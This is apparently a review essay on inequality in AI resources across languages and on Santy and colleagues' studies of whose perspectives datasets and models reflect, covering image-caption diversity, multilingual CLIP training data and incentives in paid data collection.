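Ranathunga and de Silva repeated their count of Hugging Face datasets in July 2022, about eight months after the first. The 217 languages with many speakers and institutional support had gained 611 datasets, while the 3,690 languages with the fewest speakers had gained 9. They describe this as the rich getting richer. However, the smallest languages' total grew slightly faster, by 23% from only 39 datasets, compared with 17% for the large languages. The large languages' share of datasets fell from 89% to 87%.

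*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with a gloomier conclusion. It counted the models and datasets on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages, using archived copies of the site from 2020 onwards. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same number of resources and close to 1 if a single language has nearly all of them, was 0.910. Multilingual models count once for every language they list, which makes the spread look more even than it is. With only single-language resources included, the coefficient rose to 0.966.

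Occhini and colleagues also ranked the languages by number of models. The number roughly halves with each doubling of rank down to about rank 116, and falls by about 70% with each doubling after that. Nearly all the languages above that rank are official languages of a state or an international body, which suggests that institutional support matters a great deal.

They conclude that the disparities have grown since 2020. English gained up to 50,000 models in a single year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four a year on average. These are again absolute numbers, and the two Gini coefficients describe one point in time, so none of these figures shows how much relative inequality has changed. Occhini and colleagues also note that English already has many capable systems, so another model adds little for its speakers.

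Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for about 30% of the variation in the number of models, and a language with ten times as many speakers has on average only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The calculation leaves out the 4,271 languages with no models, so it can't show whether having more speakers helps a language get its first model.

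A count of models also doesn't show whether they work. Occhini and colleagues treat a listing on Hugging Face as a sign of effort for a language, and accept that no measure on this scale can establish quality. Tests of quality cover far fewer languages. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, and asked five language models to judge them. They excluded languages with fewer than 100 claims, which left 30. Even among these, they report particular weaknesses in underrepresented languages. The most accurate model, GPT-4o, was right 73% of the time but declined to judge 43% of the claims.

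## Santy's later studies of whose views and perceptions models reflect

A count of datasets shows how much labelled data a language has, but not whose answers the labels record. English is in class 5, the best-resourced of the 2020 study's six classes, yet English speakers in Lagos, Delhi and Chicago may disagree about whether a sentence is hateful. If people in only one of these cities labelled the data, a system trained on it will tend to follow their judgement. In four later papers, Sebastin Santy and new co-authors examine which people the data represents and how developers should collect it.

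According to Santy's personal website, Santy worked on low-resource languages as a fellow at Microsoft Research, then began a doctorate at the University of Washington under Katharina Reinecke. The latest of the four papers, from 2025, still lists Santy at that university. At Microsoft, the usual problem was that data didn't exist. For example, *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2020) describes how Mehta, Santy and colleagues collected just under 12,000 translated words and sentences in Gondi, which about 2.3 million people speak in south and central India.

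### Comparing labels with the answers of different groups

Positionality means the views and experiences that people bring to their work because of their identity and background. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue that datasets and models have positionality too, because their makers decide which texts to include and who labels them. An American team building a filter for abusive comments will probably start from American examples, so the filter may miss "presstitute", an insult used in India.

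The method compares existing labels with new answers from a wider range of people:

1. Take 300 items from a dataset.
2. Ask volunteers to label them again and to describe their own background.
3. For each item, average the answers within each group, such as college graduates.
4. Calculate the correlation (Pearson's r) between a group's averages and the dataset's labels, or a model's outputs, across the items. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

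The researchers used two datasets. Social Chemistry contains everyday actions, such as "Questioning your sexual orientation", which volunteers rated from "very bad" to "very good". Dynahate contains sentences that volunteers marked as hate speech, not hate speech or unsure. The team deliberately chose items likely to divide people, so the correlations would probably be higher on more ordinary items.

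The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in online experiments to learn about themselves. The site advertised one of the tasks as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 answers, 11,294 of them on social acceptability and 5,005 on hate speech.

Santy and colleagues compared five models with the volunteers: GPT-4 on both tasks, Delphi (a model built for moral judgements) on acceptability, and Perspective API, Rewire API and HateRoBERTa on hate speech. The table shows how the volunteers' answers correlate with both datasets and with GPT-4. Volunteers are grouped by the country where they had lived longest, and only people in the United States answered the question about ethnicity.

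| Group | Answers on acceptability | Social Chemistry | GPT-4, acceptability | Dynahate | GPT-4, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| China, Japan and neighbours | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
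| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| College education | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Professional school | 460 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The datasets fit this description better than the models do. GPT-4's acceptability ratings matched those of volunteers from China, Japan and their neighbours as well as those of volunteers from English-speaking countries. Perspective API's scores correlated less with the ratings of White volunteers (0.29) than with those of any other ethnic group.

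The paper also reports that non-binary people and non-native English speakers ranked lowest on both tasks, but these rankings are only within a category. Non-binary people ranked below men and women for every dataset and model, and non-native speakers ranked below native speakers. Some groups in other categories, such as people from Latin America, had lower correlations than non-native speakers as a whole. The gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 0.24 for Dynahate to 0.01 for Perspective API.

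Santy and colleagues cite the 2020 study for the field's emphasis on English and neglect of people who aren't native speakers, but they don't use the study's classes. One can infer from the two papers together that a class 5 language can have plenty of data that still leaves out many of its speakers.

### What a correlation with a group's average can show

A group can disagree with the dataset's labels even when its ratings correlate highly with them. If the group rates every action one step more harshly than the label, the correlation is still 1.

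Averages also hide disagreement within a group. For "Telling a woman what to do", the average was −0.38 among men and −0.33 among non-binary people, both closest to "It's okay" at 0. But the variance, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 0.55 among the men and 4.33 among the non-binary people. Three answers of "very good", "bad" and "very bad" would produce the non-binary group's average and variance, even though none of them is "It's okay".

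A more serious problem is that small groups have noisier averages, which lowers their correlations even if the wider group agrees with the labels. Latin American volunteers gave 281 answers across 300 items, so their average for an item was often one person's opinion. None of their four correlations in the table was statistically significant.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each item has k answers and α measures agreement between individuals, the reliability of the average is kα ÷ (1 + (k − 1)α). Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what it would be without the noise. For non-native speakers on acceptability, k is about 7 and α is 0.40, so their correlation with Social Chemistry rises from 0.62 to about 0.68. The correlation for native speakers, who gave about 24 answers per item, barely changes. The gap between the two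 groups shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.09 for Social Chemistry and from 0.24 to about 0.13 for Dynahate. The gap for Latin America could almost disappear. The language gap therefore looks real but smaller than reported, while many of the differences between regions are too uncertain to interpret.

The correlations also can't show where a difference comes from. Santy and colleagues trace it to the choices of researchers, but they didn't measure the backgrounds of the people who built the models. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) separate the position of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the model actually shows. Correlations with a model's outputs are evidence only of its actual behaviour. Murray-Rust and colleagues also prefer "positionality" to "bias", because calling a model biased assumes a correct standard that nobody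 has stated. There is no such standard, for instance, for whether going to church is good or merely okay.

A dataset's correlations may reflect the people who originally labelled it. Dynahate's annotators were mostly White, British and aged 18 to 29, which fits its correlations well. Social Chemistry fits this explanation less well, because most of its annotators were in their thirties but its labels correlated more strongly with those of volunteers aged 20 to 30 (0.74) than with those of volunteers aged 30 to 40 (0.66).

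The volunteers weren't representative of the world's population either. People from English-speaking countries gave 73% of the answers on acceptability and 80% of those on hate speech. People under 30 gave 78% of the acceptability answers for which an age is known. The instructions and items were in English, so only people who read English could take part. Volunteers also saw the AI's answer after each item, which may have influenced their later answers.

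Santy and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including self-selection, the small size of some groups and the need for internet access. They add that demographic groups are a crude stand-in for people's beliefs, and that they did not analyze combinations of traits, such as age and ethnicity together. All of them lived in the United States, and they note that their approach assumes researchers can measure positionality.

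### Newer models

GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now several generations old. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined a similar question with 23 newer open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They used 43,402 existing ratings from 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared full distributions of answers instead of averages. If half of a group chose "not offensive at all" and half chose "very offensive", a model scores well only if it also divides its probability between those two answers. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale. They also checked the comparisons between groups after matching the number of annotators, which deals with much of the noise problem in NLPositionality.

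The models again came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Instruction tuning is extra training that makes a model follow requests. In models without it, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089. Closing a gap of that size would require moving more than a third of a model's probability by one point on the scale. In instruction-tuned models the gap was 0.047, about half as large. The models were almost equally close to men and women.

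Describing an annotator's gender, age, race or education in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues found that it moved the models' judgments closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. This is a reason for caution about using models to replace missing groups of annotators.

The study couldn't check the result for non-binary people because too few had rated the texts, and it didn't compare native with non-native speakers. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) offers some evidence on gender from users in Western regions. Most of the models it tested matched the preferences of non-binary users in 46% to 66% of cases, lower than for women or men, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 79%. The sample was small, and the paper presents the result as a reason for further study. It also found that DeepSeek-V3 did markedly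 worse with university graduates, the reverse of the education pattern found in 2023.

### What people mention when they describe a picture

People who speak different languages may also notice or mention different things. Psychologists had found that Americans tend to describe the main object in a picture, while Japanese people say more about how the objects relate. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in the data used to train models that connect pictures with text. They presented the study, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

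They used captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean from Crossmodal, a collection of 3,600 pictures captioned by speakers of many languages. GPT-4 translated every caption into English, and another model then listed the objects, attributes and relations in each. For example, "a brown dog on a sofa" has two objects (dog and sofa), one attribute (brown) and one relation (on). The researchers then compared sets of captions in one language with sets in three languages, counting each item only once.

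On average, a set of captions in one language mentioned 2.98 objects, and a set in three languages mentioned 4.35, or 46.0% more. The three-language sets also mentioned 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. These figures are averages over all seven languages, although the paper sometimes presents them as a comparison with English alone. The difference was smaller for captions written by two AI systems, with 21.9% more objects in the multilingual sets.

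Translation errors probably don't explain the result. Native speakers judged that the translations kept 98% of the important visual information, and a program trained to guess a translated caption's original language was right 16% of the time, barely above the 14% expected by chance.

The size of the effect is less certain. In a small test, 10 English speakers in the United States and 10 Japanese speakers in Japan described the same 30 pictures. Adding Japanese captions to English ones gave only 8.4% more objects than adding more English captions. The test covered one pair of languages, so it isn't directly comparable with the main result of 46%, but it suggests that figure may be too high for some language combinations.

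Models learn these habits from their training data. Ye and colleagues trained copies of a captioning model on the same pictures, but gave each copy AI-written captions translated from a different language. On a measure of how many concepts two captions share, the copy trained on captions from Japanese scored 0.266 against new captions from Japanese but 0.212 against those from English.

All seven languages are in classes 4 and 5 of the 2020 study. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about languages with little data, whose speakers might describe pictures even more differently.

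### Why captions in other languages help on English tasks

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, tested whether this variety is useful. Santy was the third author, and the team presented the paper at NeurIPS. They started with 128 million captioned images from the web, about a third of which had English captions.

Developers usually filter such collections with a model that scores how well each caption fits its picture. These filters tend to favour English, so they keep mostly English pairs even though most of the original pairs are not in English. Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions into English before filtering, to give a good picture with a Turkish caption, for example, a better chance of being kept. They then trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each version of the data for the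 same number of steps.

The table shows scores out of 100. ImageNet is a standard test of recognising objects, with pictures mostly from North America and Western Europe. GeoDE contains pictures of common objects from six regions, and its column shows the model's score for the region where it did worst.

| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
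| English captions only | 16.0 | 28.3 | 32.7 | 66.6 |
| Usual filtering | 25.6 | 31.6 | 35.0 | 68.8 |
| Usual filtering, then translation | 25.6 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 66.8 |
| Translation, then filtering | 25.6 | 32.9 | 35.9 | 70.9 |
| Usual and translated sets combined | 51.2 | 33.6 | 36.1 | 72.5 |

Translating the captions after filtering, as in the third row, doesn't change which pictures are chosen, and it makes the model worse, probably because translation adds errors. The gain in the fourth row must therefore come from the pairs that pass the filter only after translation. About a third of the pictures in the fourth row's set differ from those chosen by the usual filtering.

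Many of the new pictures show things that English captions rarely mention, such as the kiji, Japan's national bird. Others show familiar objects that can look very different from one country to another, such as stoves. A model that has seen more kinds of stove should recognise stoves better, even when the test is in English. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a simple program to tell pictures with English captions from the rest, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger sets filtered in the usual way did worse than the combined set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain.

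The improvement is modest but fairly consistent. With ten times as much training, the combined set still beat the usual filtering by 4.2 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on average, although translated captions alone no longer raised the average. Accuracy on GeoDE rose most for pictures from Africa, by 5.5%, even though African languages made up little of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues call this unexpected, and their experiments don't explain it.

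They cite NLPositionality and the caption study but not the 2020 study, so the following link to its classes is an inference. Developers who care only about results in English now have a practical reason to keep data from other languages. That reason doesn't extend to most languages in class 0, because the translation model covered about 200 languages and a language with almost no text online has few captions to translate.

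### Paying people for data

Each of these studies depended on people judging or describing something with reasonable care. In *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of collecting such data discourages that care. An earlier version was called *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*.

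Companies and researchers often split the work into tasks that take seconds and pay a small amount for each. This produces a lot of data quickly, but workers lose sight of the purpose and learn to finish as fast as possible. Some workers now give the tasks to a chatbot, so developers get a model's answers when they paid for human ones. According to the paper, raising the pay or tightening the checks makes workers focus even more on the reward, and quality falls further.

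The psychological evidence includes a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Those promised a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than the others, and their pictures were rated slightly lower. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues contrast paid tasks with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute because they find it worthwhile. They suggest collecting more data through activities people would choose anyway, especially games. In the ESP Game, introduced in 2004, players labelled millions of pictures for fun. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no game that has supplied machine learning with data over a long period.

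One objection is that unpaid contributors are rarely a balanced group. LabintheWild offers no money, and most of the answers in NLPositionality came from English-speaking countries. Wikipedia is even more unequal, as the 2020 study's comparison of Dutch and Somali showed. The position paper doesn't discuss that study, so this comparison is an inference, but it suggests that relying on volunteers could widen the gaps between languages. A project that pays contributors can recruit Somali speakers who don't have time to work for free.

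Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that motivation varies between cultures, that some groups may be overrepresented, and that contributors deserve fair compensation. They suggest rewarding people afterwards, without promising anything in advance, so that money doesn't become the motive. But people who need the income can't plan around a payment they don't know is coming.
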